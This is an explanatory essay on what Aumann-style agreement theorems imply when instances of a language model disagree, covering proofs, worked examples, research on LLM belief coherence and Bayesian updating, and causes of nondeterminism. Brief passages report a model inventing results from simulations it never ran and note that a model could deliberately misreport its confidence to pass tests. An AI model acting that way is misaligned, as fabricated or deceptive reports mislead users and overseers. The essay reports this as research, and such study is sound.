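# What agreement theorems imply about persistent disagreement between AI model instances

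## What do agreement theorems say about persistent disagreement?

An agreement theorem is a mathematical result about when rational agents can hold different opinions on the same question. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the best-known one in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). He showed that if two people start with the same probabilities for everything, and each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then those current probabilities must be equal. This holds even if the two have seen quite different evidence. Real people often disagree, even with others whose judgment they respect, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about which of the theorem's assumptions people fail to meet.

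An operator can run the same language model, a program that produces text, many times at once. The separate runs often answer the same question differently, and they may still disagree after each has received the others' answers. Yet they share the same training, so they seem to fit the theorem's assumptions far better than any two people do. If they keep disagreeing, one run might be reporting something other than its actual estimate, or the runs might lack the computation to work out what their evidence implies. The difference might also be noise from the random way in which models generate text. If the runs use different models, training might have given those models different starting beliefs. The theorem's exact assumptions determine how it bears on each of these explanations.

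### States, cells and common knowledge

A state is one way the world might be, in every respect that matters to the question at hand. Exactly one state is the true one. An event is a set of states. For example, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. An agent's prior is the probability it assigns to each state before taking its particular evidence into account. Agents have a common prior if they all start from the same prior.

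Evidence enters as an information partition. This sorts the states into non-overlapping cells, and the agent learns which cell contains the true state, and nothing more. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk for high-school students, has a simple case. Someone is an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman, each with probability 25%. You find out the person's sex and your friend finds out whether the person is young or old. If the truth is "old woman", your cell is {old woman, young woman} and your friend's is {old woman, old man}. Asked for the probability that the person is a woman, you answer 100% and your friend answers 50%. These answers are posteriors, the probabilities that remain after the evidence is in. For an event A and a cell C, the posterior is the share of the cell's prior probability that lies inside the event:

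$$p(A \mid C) = \frac{p(A \cap C)}{p(C)}$$

The hard notion is common knowledge. An event is common knowledge between two agents if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. That sounds impossible to check, but partitions make it easy. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, a set of lecture notes, pictures an ant that starts on the true state. The ant can walk to any state in the same cell of the first agent's partition, then to any state in the same cell of the second agent's partition, then use the first partition again, for as long as it likes. An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains every state the ant can reach. (The sets of mutually reachable states form a partition of their own, which mathematicians call the meet.)

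Common knowledge requires more than each agent knowing the other's opinion, as a four-state example from Aumann shows. The states are equally likely, the event is {1,4}, and the true state is 1. Alice can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Bob can tell only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. Alice therefore gives the event probability 1/2, and Bob gives it 1/3. Alice knows Bob's probability because it would be 1/3 in either state she considers possible, and Bob knows hers because it is 1/2 in every state. They know each other's opinions and still differ, but the opinions are not common knowledge, because Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice wouldn't know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. If Bob now announces 1/3, he publicly rules out state 4. If Alice then announces 1/2, she rules out state 3, where she would have said 0, and Bob moves to 1/2.

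### Aumann's theorem and its proof

The theorem: if two agents have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

Aumann wrote that he published it "with some diffidence", because with the right framework in place the mathematics is trivial. The proof takes a few lines. Let P be the set of all states reachable from the true one, and suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for A is q₁ and Bob's is q₂. P is a union of whole cells of Alice's partition; call them P₁, P₂ and so on. Because her posterior is common knowledge, it must be q₁ in every one of these cells, and not just in the cell she actually holds. If it were different in some reachable cell, the chain of "knows that the other knows" would break there. So for each cell

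$$p(A \cap P_j) = q_1\, p(P_j)$$

and adding these up over all the cells gives p(A ∩ P) = q₁ p(P). P is also a union of whole cells of Bob's partition, so the same sum for him gives p(A ∩ P) = q₂ p(P). Hence q₁ = q₂. Both numbers equal the probability of A given P, that is, given only what is common knowledge.

The theorem doesn't require the agents to share their evidence, or even to know what kind of evidence the other has. In Aumann's example, two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and each privately sees one toss. The one who sees heads puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each infers the other's toss and both move to 1/2. If each person instead sees several tosses without knowing how many the other saw, neither can tell from the other's number how much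 evidence the other has, because heads-heads-heads-tails also gives 2/3 and heads-tails-tails-tails also gives 1/3. Each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and one exchange may not bring them to agreement. But the theorem implies that if they keep exchanging revised numbers, they can't settle on different ones.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis described how agents can reach common knowledge of their posteriors. They showed that when there are finitely many states, two agents who take turns announcing their posteriors and update on what they hear will, after finitely many steps, have posteriors that are common knowledge and therefore equal. The process ends because each informative announcement splits one of the hearer's cells, split cells never rejoin, and a finite set of states can be divided only finitely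 many times.

Liang works through a case with nine equally likely states, which is worth following closely because the agents say the same thing twice before anything seems to happen. The event is {3,4}. Alice's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Bob's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. State 1 is true. In a version where the two speak in turn, the conversation runs like this:

| Announcement | What it excludes | States still open in public |
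|---|---|---|
| (before anyone speaks) | | 1 to 9 |
| Alice: 1/3 | On {7,8,9} she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | On {5,6} he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | On {4} she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | Nothing further | 1 to 3 |

Bob learns nothing from Alice's first announcement of 1/3, because he already knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Alice learns nothing from Bob's 1/2 either, because she could already work out from {1,2,3} that he holds {1,2,3,4}. But after his announcement, Bob can be sure that Alice knows his cell. If she held {4,5,6}, she would now combine it with {1,2,3,4}, conclude that the state is 4, and announce a probability of 1. She repeats 1/3 instead, so Bob rules out state 4 and lowers his estimate from 1/2 to 1/3.

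Bob works out what Alice must have seen to say what she said, and in particular what she must have seen not to change her mind, rather than compromising with her. By the 1982 result, their exchange ends in fewer than six steps, because the two agents have six cells between them. Scott Aaronson's 2004 paper *The Complexity of Agreement* showed that approximate agreement needs only a moderate number of messages, however much the agents know.

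### Nobody can announce which way the other will differ

Aumann's theorem describes the end of a conversation, when nobody has anything left to revise. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved a result that applies during the conversation. If Alice and Bob have a common prior, Alice can never reliably tell Bob that his estimate at some later time will be higher than her present one, or that it will be lower. This holds even if Bob gets new private evidence in the meantime.

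Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* gives a counterintuitive example. Alice and Bob discuss whether anyone will build useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5%, and Alice replies 90%. According to Aaronson, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, not the 10% or 15% that most people would guess he might move to out of politeness or respect. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Alice already took Bob's 5% into account when she said 90%. Bob will now combine her 90% with the rest of what he knows, and when Alice averages his next estimate over everything else he might know, she gets 90%.

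Aaronson words this as a fact about Alice's own expectation. That is strictly correct only if Alice's number reveals everything relevant that she knows. It fails in the nine-state exchange, where Alice says 1/3 while certain that Bob will answer 1/2. But she would also have said 1/3 on {4,5,6}. Over the six states that her announcement leaves open, Bob answers 1/2 in four and 0 in two, which averages to exactly 1/3. So the equality holds for anyone who has heard only the numbers. Alice can't tell Bob her prediction without making it false. If she added "and you will come out higher than me", Bob would conclude that the state is 1, 2 or 3 and answer 1/3.

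The public version is useful to an outsider who has only a transcript. When two such agents take turns, the sequence of announced numbers is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In the example, after Bob's 1/2, Alice says 1/3 with probability 3/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, which again averages to 1/2. In his 2015 talk, Aaronson says that rational disagreements should move like an unbiased random walk until they end in complete agreement. Hardly any human arguments do this. If a friend gives a liberal opinion and you reply with a more conservative one, you can safely bet that your friend's next opinion will still be to the left of yours, but you shouldn't be able to if you are both Bayesians with a common prior.

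### Agreement without the truth

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin, look only at their own, and estimate the probability that the two coins match. Alice sees heads, so the coins match if Bob's also shows heads, which has probability 1/2. Her answer would have been the same if she had seen tails, and the same reasoning applies to Bob. Both announce 1/2, and neither learns anything from the other's number. They agree immediately, and it is common knowledge that they do. But if they showed each other their coins, they would know for certain whether the coins match.

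Liang presents an abstract version of this case, with four numbered states instead of coins, to show that exchanging opinions is not the same as pooling evidence. An announced probability summarizes an agent's evidence and can omit the very detail that would have settled the question when combined with the other agent's. The agents in the theorem converge on what their shared prior implies given their common knowledge, which may be very little. Aaronson points out that two agents who ignored their evidence and always estimated 1/2 would agree before exchanging a single message. So the theorem doesn't justify treating agreement as a sign of truth, but it does help us interpret disagreement.

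### The theorem as a diagnosis

If certain conditions guarantee agreement, disagreement means that at least one of them fails. In *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?*, Konigsberg applies Aumann's framework to language models and interprets the theorem to mean that agents who know each other's opinions and still differ have different priors, update in a non-Bayesian way, or lack common knowledge of their opinions. The agents must also trust what they tell each other, because an insincere report does not state the agent's actual posterior. This condition is easy to overlook because Aumann mentions it only in passing.

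Each failure breaks the proof at a different place. If the priors differ, Alice's and Bob's sums use different probabilities for the same set P, so the results need not match. If an agent does not update by Bayes' rule, its number in a cell is no longer the share of that cell's probability inside the event, so the proof cannot form the sums. Without common knowledge, an agent's number may change from one reachable cell to the next. If the agents report insincerely, their true posteriors may take any values, and the theorem does not apply to the numbers they announce.

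Persistent disagreement shows that at least one of the theorem's assumptions fails, but not which one. Aumann recognized this in his own paper. People who respect one another do disagree about probabilities, which might suggest that their priors differ. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of errors. By errors he meant systematic biases of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had documented, not arithmetic mistakes.

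The length of a disagreement in a single transcript does not show that the agents are irrational. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall from their earlier work that for any number n, there is a rational conversation in which one agent repeats one opinion and the other repeats a different one, n times each, before they suddenly agree. They then prove the stronger result that any finite sequence of alternating opinions can open a rational dialogue, given some common prior and pair of partitions, unless one agent states a probability of exactly 0 or 1 and the other does not agree at once. In one of their examples, both agents say 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4.

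Their proof builds the conversation backward from its last opinion. To add an earlier opinion, it adds two states to each of the opening speaker's cells, one inside the event and one outside. The weights on these states are chosen so that the speaker would state the required number whatever the evidence, which means the new opinion reveals nothing. If one of the added states were the true state, the other agent would recognize it immediately and answer 0 or 1. Any answer in between therefore eliminates the added states, and the rest of the dialogue proceeds as before.

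This result is strong because it allows any assumption about what each agent privately knows. It limits an observer less if they know something about the agents' evidence. An observer with many conversations can also look for predictable drift of the kind Hanson's theorem excludes, since hidden evidence could explain that drift only if its pattern repeated across conversations.

### What Aumann left unstated

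A more basic objection is that the list of suspects is too short. Two agents can share a prior, update on it correctly, speak sincerely, have common knowledge of each other's opinions, and still disagree. The philosopher Harvey Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but that his statement of the theorem omits. All four concern what the agents commonly know about each other:

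- which prior it is that they share;
- that each of them updates by conditionalization, the Bayesian rule that keeps the prior's proportions within the cell;
- that whenever one of them knows something, that agent also knows that they know it;
- that each of them updates only on true propositions.

For each of these assumptions, Lederman builds a small model in which it fails and the agents openly disagree. The second model is the most instructive. There are six equally likely states, and the event is {1,6}. Arnheim's cells are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, so his posterior is 1/3 in either cell. Diotima's cells are {1,2} and {3,4,5,6}. On {1,2} she updates correctly and gets 1/2. On {3,4,5,6} the correct posterior is 1/4, but she would give state 6 too much weight and get 1/2 again. If state 1 is true, both agents have updated their common prior without error, and it is common knowledge that he says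 1/3 and she says 1/2. They can disagree forever, because Arnheim can't exclude state 3, where Diotima would have said 1/2 by mistake, so he learns nothing from her answer.

The model for the first assumption has seven states. In each state the two agents share a prior and commonly know that they do, but the prior varies between states. One agent gives an event probability 2/3, the other gives it 1/2, and both probabilities are common knowledge. In the model for the third assumption, a woman judges the size of a rectangle from a distance, so her knowledge of its size is inexact, and she doesn't know exactly how inexact. She gives a certain event probability 1/2 whichever rectangle appears, while a man who knows the set-up but learns nothing about the outcome gives it 5/8. The model for the fourth has only two states. One agent is certain of the second state in both, while the other thinks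 either state is possible and so allows that the first agent may be mistaken. Even in the second state, where neither has a false belief, they openly disagree. Lederman thinks this may be the most intuitive route to rational disagreement, since we very often consider it possible that others are wrong.

He concedes that some of the models feel artificial. But they don't have to be realistic to support the logical point that disagreement between agents whose opinions are common knowledge does not prove that their priors differ or that either has reasoned badly. They may disagree just because they can't take each other's competence for granted. Separately, Lederman (2017) argues that there are barriers in principle to strict common knowledge, even in a textbook case of something being public. This seems less damaging because, as Hanson notes, economists have derived similar agreement results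 from common belief, which replaces knowledge with high probability.

### Instances, copies and different models

To apply agreement theorems to AI, we have to define the agents. An instance is one running conversation or process of a model. It has its own context (the text the model has received so far) and its own random draws, because a model usually picks each next piece of text partly by chance. Copies are instances with identical weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model turns a context into text. Different models have different weights, even if the same company trained them on much the same data.

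The natural way to apply the theorem to copies of a model is to treat the weights as the prior, the context as private information, and a stated probability as the posterior. Copies then look almost ideal for the theorem. They have identical weights and therefore, as Konigsberg observes, the same distribution of outputs for any given input, whereas two people have different genes and childhoods, and nobody can inspect their priors. The copies' opinions are also easy to share, since a program can paste each copy's full answer into the other's context.

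Different models are a much weaker case. It is tempting to think that two models share a prior because both learned from most of the internet, but Konigsberg argues that this confuses the training data with the prior. The data is only an input to the process that produces the prior. A different architecture, different fine-tuning, or just a different random starting point will turn the same data into different weights. (Whether rational agents could accept such differences as legitimate is an old dispute about human priors too.)

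Even copies of a model fit the theorem less closely than they seem to. Aumann's agents are Bayesian by definition, and a language model is not. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for recording the reasoning of AI agents so that others can audit it, calls the step from the theorem to debates among language models "a modeling assumption, not a theorem", since agents built on one base model only approximate a common prior. Lederman's conditions are also a problem. An instance that receives a message from a copy typically has only the text, which doesn't guarantee that the sender runs on the same weights. If the instance does have that guarantee, any evidence that its own reasoning sometimes goes wrong is also evidence about its copy, so, like Arnheim, it can't take the other's number at face value.

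Disagreement is hardest to justify between two copies with exactly the same context. Private information could justify almost any disagreement between people, but these copies have none that bears on the question, so they should agree without needing a conversation. The economist John Harsanyi held, in Aumann's summary, that people who have always received precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Two copies given one prompt have the same prior and the same evidence, so they should have the same posterior before either hears from the other. If their answers still differ, the difference must come from how the system ran, usually from random draws. Aumann's model has no such randomness, because a Bayesian agent's prior and evidence fully determine its posterior.

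## Do language models hold beliefs to which the theorems apply?

Konigsberg takes the random differences between copies as a sign that language models have no beliefs at all, so nothing in them corresponds to the posteriors in Aumann's theorem. He accepts that separately trained models have different priors and that every model has limited computation, but he considers both facts secondary. If models have no beliefs, there is little point in asking why two instances disagree, because they have only produced different text.

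### The argument that models have no beliefs

In Aumann's framework, a belief is a probability assigned to an event in the world, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words and word fragments. Konigsberg imagines a model that outputs "The probability of rain tomorrow is 70%". It may do so because the sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt, without having assigned 0.7 to rain. He also argues that models don't revise beliefs. When an instance changes its answer in a debate, it is computing a new output from an input that now includes the other side's reply. Finally, he thinks a belief needs a subject with a coherent view of the world, and that a probability distribution is not such a subject.

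His other argument is about information. Copies with the same prompt have no private information, and he thinks the same is true of different models. Training gave them different functions from input to output, but neither has observed anything about the question that the other lacks. He turns this into three definitions:

- *Genuine disagreement*: two agents share a prior P, their evidence places them in cells Π₁(ω) and Π₂(ω) at the true state ω, and P(A | Π₁(ω)) ≠ P(A | Π₂(ω)).
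- *Pseudo-disagreement*: two text generators receive the same input x, and f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x), because their output distributions differ or because the draws from them do.
- *Intra-model pseudo-disagreement*: two draws from a single model's distribution f(x) differ.

He then states two propositions informally. In a genuine disagreement, learning the other agent's posterior generally rules out some states of the world, so the disagreement is evidence. In a pseudo-disagreement, the divergence rules out nothing, so an observer learns about the models' output distributions but has no reason to change their mind about the question. On his account, agreement is no more informative, because models with similar training will produce similar outputs whether or not they are right. *TRACE* similarly warns that agreement among repeated samples from one model may reflect only which answers are familiar to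 it.

Konigsberg answers four objections. The first is that some researchers have found internal activity in models that tracks whether statements are true. He replies that a thermometer tracks temperature without believing that it's cold, and that training can separate what a model represents from what it outputs. He grants that differences between separately trained models carry information, but only about the models. Humans don't have common priors either, but he thinks they meet the theorem's conditions approximately, whereas models have no beliefs for it to apply to. He also denies that his view makes AI outputs useless, because repeated sampling can produce a correct answer that a model rarely gives, and widely scattered answers can indicate that a question is difficult or ambiguous.

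### Outputs can be evidence without being beliefs

A thermometer has no beliefs, but its reading is still evidence about the temperature, so it is an awkward example for Konigsberg. If a second thermometer next to it gives a different reading, anyone who trusted the first should trust it less. A reading is evidence because it correlates with the temperature, and a model's output can correlate with the truth in the same way.

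Suppose two models each answer yes/no questions correctly 70% of the time, whichever answer is right. Their errors are independent, and before anyone asks them, yes and no are equally likely. If the first model outputs yes, the probability of yes is 0.70. If the second also outputs yes, it rises to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.7}{0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

If the second outputs no, the two answers cancel and an observer's probability falls from 0.70 back to 0.50. If it outputs yes, the probability rises to 0.84. This calculation uses only the models' accuracy, so it holds whether or not either model believes anything.

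This contradicts the proposition that pseudo-disagreement is empty, at least as Konigsberg words it. He says that a different output from the second model gives a human observer no reason to update their beliefs about the world. A weaker claim still holds. Someone who hears only that the models disagreed, and not which one said yes, learns nothing about the answer, because the models disagree 42% of the time whether the truth is yes or no.

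How much weight agreement between two models deserves depends heavily on how independent their errors are. If the two models always make the same errors, the second output repeats the first and the probability stays at 0.70. If the second model repeats the first half the time and answers independently otherwise, two yeses raise the probability to about 0.75. A yes and a no still give 0.50, because in this symmetric case shared errors make disagreement rarer without changing what it implies. Researchers have to measure how often real models make the same errors.

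Konigsberg has a stronger case when the copies have the same prompt. For any one question and fixed settings, the model has a fixed chance of answering yes. Sampling helps an observer estimate that chance, but once they know it, more samples add no information about the world. The chance itself can still be evidence if the model tends to answer yes more often when yes is true. Konigsberg comes close to conceding this when he says that scattered answers can show that a question is difficult, because learning this is a reason to rely less on the first answer.

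None of this makes Aumann's theorem apply, though. An observer can use two thermometers without either thermometer updating on the other, whereas the theorem requires a posterior on both sides. It doesn't require everything that Konigsberg requires of a belief. Aumann's agents consist of a prior and a partition, and he never mentions stakes or a subject in his proof. Whether the theorem applies to models therefore depends on whether some number that we can get from a model behaves as a posterior would.

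### Three kinds of belief report

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that models may plausibly have credences, meaning degrees of confidence in propositions, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models have credences, the usual ways of measuring them might not work. *BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how flattery distorts a model's reasoning, sets aside the question of inner states and uses "belief" to mean the probability that researchers get by asking the model. The theorem applies to these probabilities if they have the right properties.

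The simplest way to measure a model's credence is to ask it for a probability. But the model samples its answer at random, as it does any other text, and Keeling and Street point out that a single report could therefore miss the credence by chance. A stated probability should at least be stable when the question is repeated and consistent with the model's behavior.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang et al., 2026) turns the requirement that a model's stated probability fit its actions into two tests. First, the stated probability should reflect everything the model knows that affects its decision, so once we have it, the model's action shouldn't help us predict whether the claim is true. Second, as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift toward the actions that make more sense if the claim is true.

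Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four medical diagnosis tasks. Each model stated a probability in one context and chose in another whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the action carried information about the patient that the stated probability lacked. The gap was small for the stronger models: adding the action to a statistical predictor reduced its error by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, compared with 15% for Llama. In a second test, choices clearly shifted in the right direction in 9 combinations and clearly failed to in one. A stronger model's stated probability therefore seems to be a usable but incomplete summary of what guides its decisions. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated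 model could pass both tests while misreporting on purpose.

**Sampled frequencies.** Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result depends on temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more or less random. The model gives each possible token k a raw score x_k, and the temperature T controls how the scores become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

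If a model has two possible one-token answers and one has probability 0.70 at temperature 1, that answer will appear about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5 and 60% of the time at temperature 2. The operator can therefore change the apparent confidence without changing the model. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from the full distribution. Even then, they find no clear account of why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it. There is reason to expect a mismatch, because an agent that is 70% sure of yes and wants to be right should answer yes every time, so a frequency of 100% needn't mean certainty. For one-token answers, researchers can read the output probability directly instead of sampling, but that probability needn't match the model's confidence either.

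**Activation readings.** Researchers can also train a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts some fact from a language model's internal activations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four criteria for counting what a probe finds as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model. Coherence alone isn't enough, because many patterns in the activations may look roughly coherent.

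The criterion of use is the hardest to meet. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained probes on three open-weight models playing games with hidden information, such as an opponent's card. The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements for four of the five hidden facts. But the researchers trained the probes on the true answers, so the probes find the best information they can extract, which may not be the information that drives the model's choices. When the researchers shifted the activations toward a different view of the opponent's strategy in simple two-action games, play moved the expected way in around 70% of trials, against 50% by chance. In one model's poker games, the effect was close to chance. The models also often failed to act on good information in their activations: in about 95% of the two-action games, the best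 response to the probe's reading would have earned more than the model's actual play.

### Whether the probabilities fit together

Whichever report we choose, its numbers can be posteriors only if they obey the laws of probability. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested this on 160 items that each had three possible labels. The researchers asked separately whether the label was X and whether it was not X, then checked whether the two probabilities summed to one. For Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off, the sum differed from one by 0.293 on average when the researchers read the probability from the first token of the answer, and by 0.122 when the model stated it. For Jev, a system built to return probabilities instead of text, the difference was 0.064.

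The two readings of Qwen also erred in opposite directions. Its first-token probabilities for a claim and its negation usually summed to less than 1, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model rejected both. Its stated probabilities summed to slightly more than 1 on average. The weights and questions were the same, so at most one of these readings can be the model's posterior.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that an agent would accept at its own stated probabilities but that lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative would pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. The researchers asked three models about related future events, such as whether a film's review score would pass various thresholds. When they asked each question in a separate chat, they could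 construct Dutch books in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. When they asked all the related questions in one dialogue, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

This matters for copies, because separate chats are separate instances with the same weights. An instance keeps its answers consistent when the earlier ones are in its context, but a set of instances doesn't behave like one coherent agent. Random variation probably explains some of this incoherence, since any mismatch, however small, permits a Dutch book. Still, the incoherence weakens the natural assumption that the weights are a prior which every copy shares. The weights determine how the model responds to each context, but its responses to different contexts need not fit any single set of probabilities.

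### Whether models update as Bayes requires

Bayes' rule has a convenient form for comparing two hypotheses, c₁ and c₂. When evidence x arrives, the change in the log odds should equal the log of how much better c₁ predicted x than c₂ did:

$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how far models shifted their odds after seeing evidence with the shift Bayes' theorem implies, calculating both from the models' own token probabilities in 6,460 cases. In one case, a speaker's preference for "social observers" should shift the odds that their favorite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare. The correlation between actual and implied shifts rose strongly with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to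 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 14.8 billion parameters. But every model updated too little, typically by about 30% to 48% of the amount its own probabilities implied. These were small models without instruction training or step-by-step reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about current systems.

Reasoning makes a large difference to how closely models follow Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues invented protein classes that no model could have seen in training. The prompt contained everything needed to compute the posterior: a prior over eight classes, the formulas linking each class to experimental results, and the results themselves. Without reasoning, models ended up giving the correct class at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, recent models computed almost exactly the right posterior.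 In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported results from simulations it had never run. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian benchmark.

When nobody supplies the prior and the formulas, researchers can still check the martingale property, which means that a single agent can't expect its own probability to move in a particular direction. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) introduced this test for models that learn from examples in a prompt and found violations on artificial tasks. Critics also object that the order of the examples affects a model's predictions even when it shouldn't. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that the predictions are still close to the Bayesian ones, and closer to them than to a simple non-Bayesian alternative.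 On this view, order causes errors around a roughly Bayesian average, so any two particular runs may still deviate from that average.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the property to a model's own reasoning. They had GPT-4o rate how strongly a model's text supported a claim at successive steps, then fitted a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief:

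$$\Delta b = \beta_1\, b_{\text{prior}} + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

If the martingale property holds, β₁ should be zero on average. A positive value means that reasoning tends to push the model further toward the side it already favored. For step-by-step reasoning, β₁ was positive in 51 of 54 setups, which covered six models, three kinds of prompt and three subject areas. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions, 0.086 for decisions on academic papers and 0.103 for contested questions of value. When β₁ is 0.1, a claim that starts at 0.8 gains an average of 0.06 more per reasoning step than one that starts at 0.2, and this can add up over a long chain. In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in setups with larger violations of the martingale property.

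Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings can't easily explain this pattern. If GPT-4o rated a starting belief too high by chance, its next rating would tend to be lower, which would make β₁ negative. But the pattern could arise if GPT-4o systematically rated longer arguments as more confident. Other judges' ratings correlated well with GPT-4o's, but those judges might share the same bias.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, adding each answer to the context. The probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The researchers describe the settled probabilities as the model's true belief, which seems doubtful because repetition could make the answers less accurate. On a set of commonsense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time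 when the researchers used its repeated answers. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers brought accuracy back to 78%. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, having no predictable drift (the martingale property) is necessary for Bayesian beliefs but not sufficient.

Updating can also get worse as a conversation goes on. In the game experiments by Sobotka and colleagues, the activation readings initially changed much as Bayes' rule required, but by round 10 of the two-action games the correlation had fallen to less than half its starting value.

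### Which parts of the theorem carry over

Of the theorems' assumptions, conditionalization applies best to language models. A current model that can reason and run code will often update correctly when given an explicit prior and explicit data, and we can then reasonably treat its stated probability as a posterior. The common prior assumption also applies in that setting, because two instances given the same prior in their prompts share it in a fairly literal sense, even if they run on different models.

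On open-ended questions, both assumptions are much rougher approximations. The prior is then whatever the weights imply, and separate chats with one model can imply probabilities that contradict each other. Two copies may therefore disagree because slightly different wording drew inconsistent answers from the same weights, rather than because either has evidence the other lacks. Anyone who applies the theorem here must also use the same kind of belief report for every instance, because a first-token probability from one copy could differ from a stated probability from another even if nothing else differed.

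Aumann's assumption that an agent's evidence determines its posterior doesn't hold for single outputs. It can hold for averages, because over many runs the average stated probabilities of two copies with the same context and settings must converge to the same value, however much individual runs differ. For a single pair of conflicting answers, the 70% calculation is more useful than the theorem, because it uses each answer as a fallible signal and requires no assumption about what either copy believes.

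## Why do copies of one model give different answers?

Copies of a model have identical weights, so if they answer the same question differently, the cause must be random sampling, differences in hardware arithmetic, or differences in context. Only a difference in context can give one copy evidence that another lacks, and many such differences don't.

### Random draws and rounding errors

The software that runs a language model draws each token at random, so improbable tokens sometimes come up, and the model then builds on them. In a long chain of reasoning, one unusual word near the start can lead to a different method and a different answer.

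Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation in a model's output but doesn't eliminate it, even though the software then always takes the most probable token. *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a 2026 test of language models as judges, measured how often a model's verdict flipped when it judged the same material repeatedly. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

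The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the remaining variation to its source in 2025. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, it gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". (Queens is part of New York City, so different texts don't always disagree.)

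The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so an answer can depend on how busy the server was. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding these routines to SGLang, a widely used program for running models, which made it about 34% slower on average.

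A rounding error changes the output only if the two most probable tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Near-ties matter most in long reasoning, which contains many of them, because each can change all the text that follows. The researchers ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. On one set of competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of a small reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with under 2 points for a non-reasoning model of similar size. With more precise 32-bit arithmetic, the variation on these problems disappeared.

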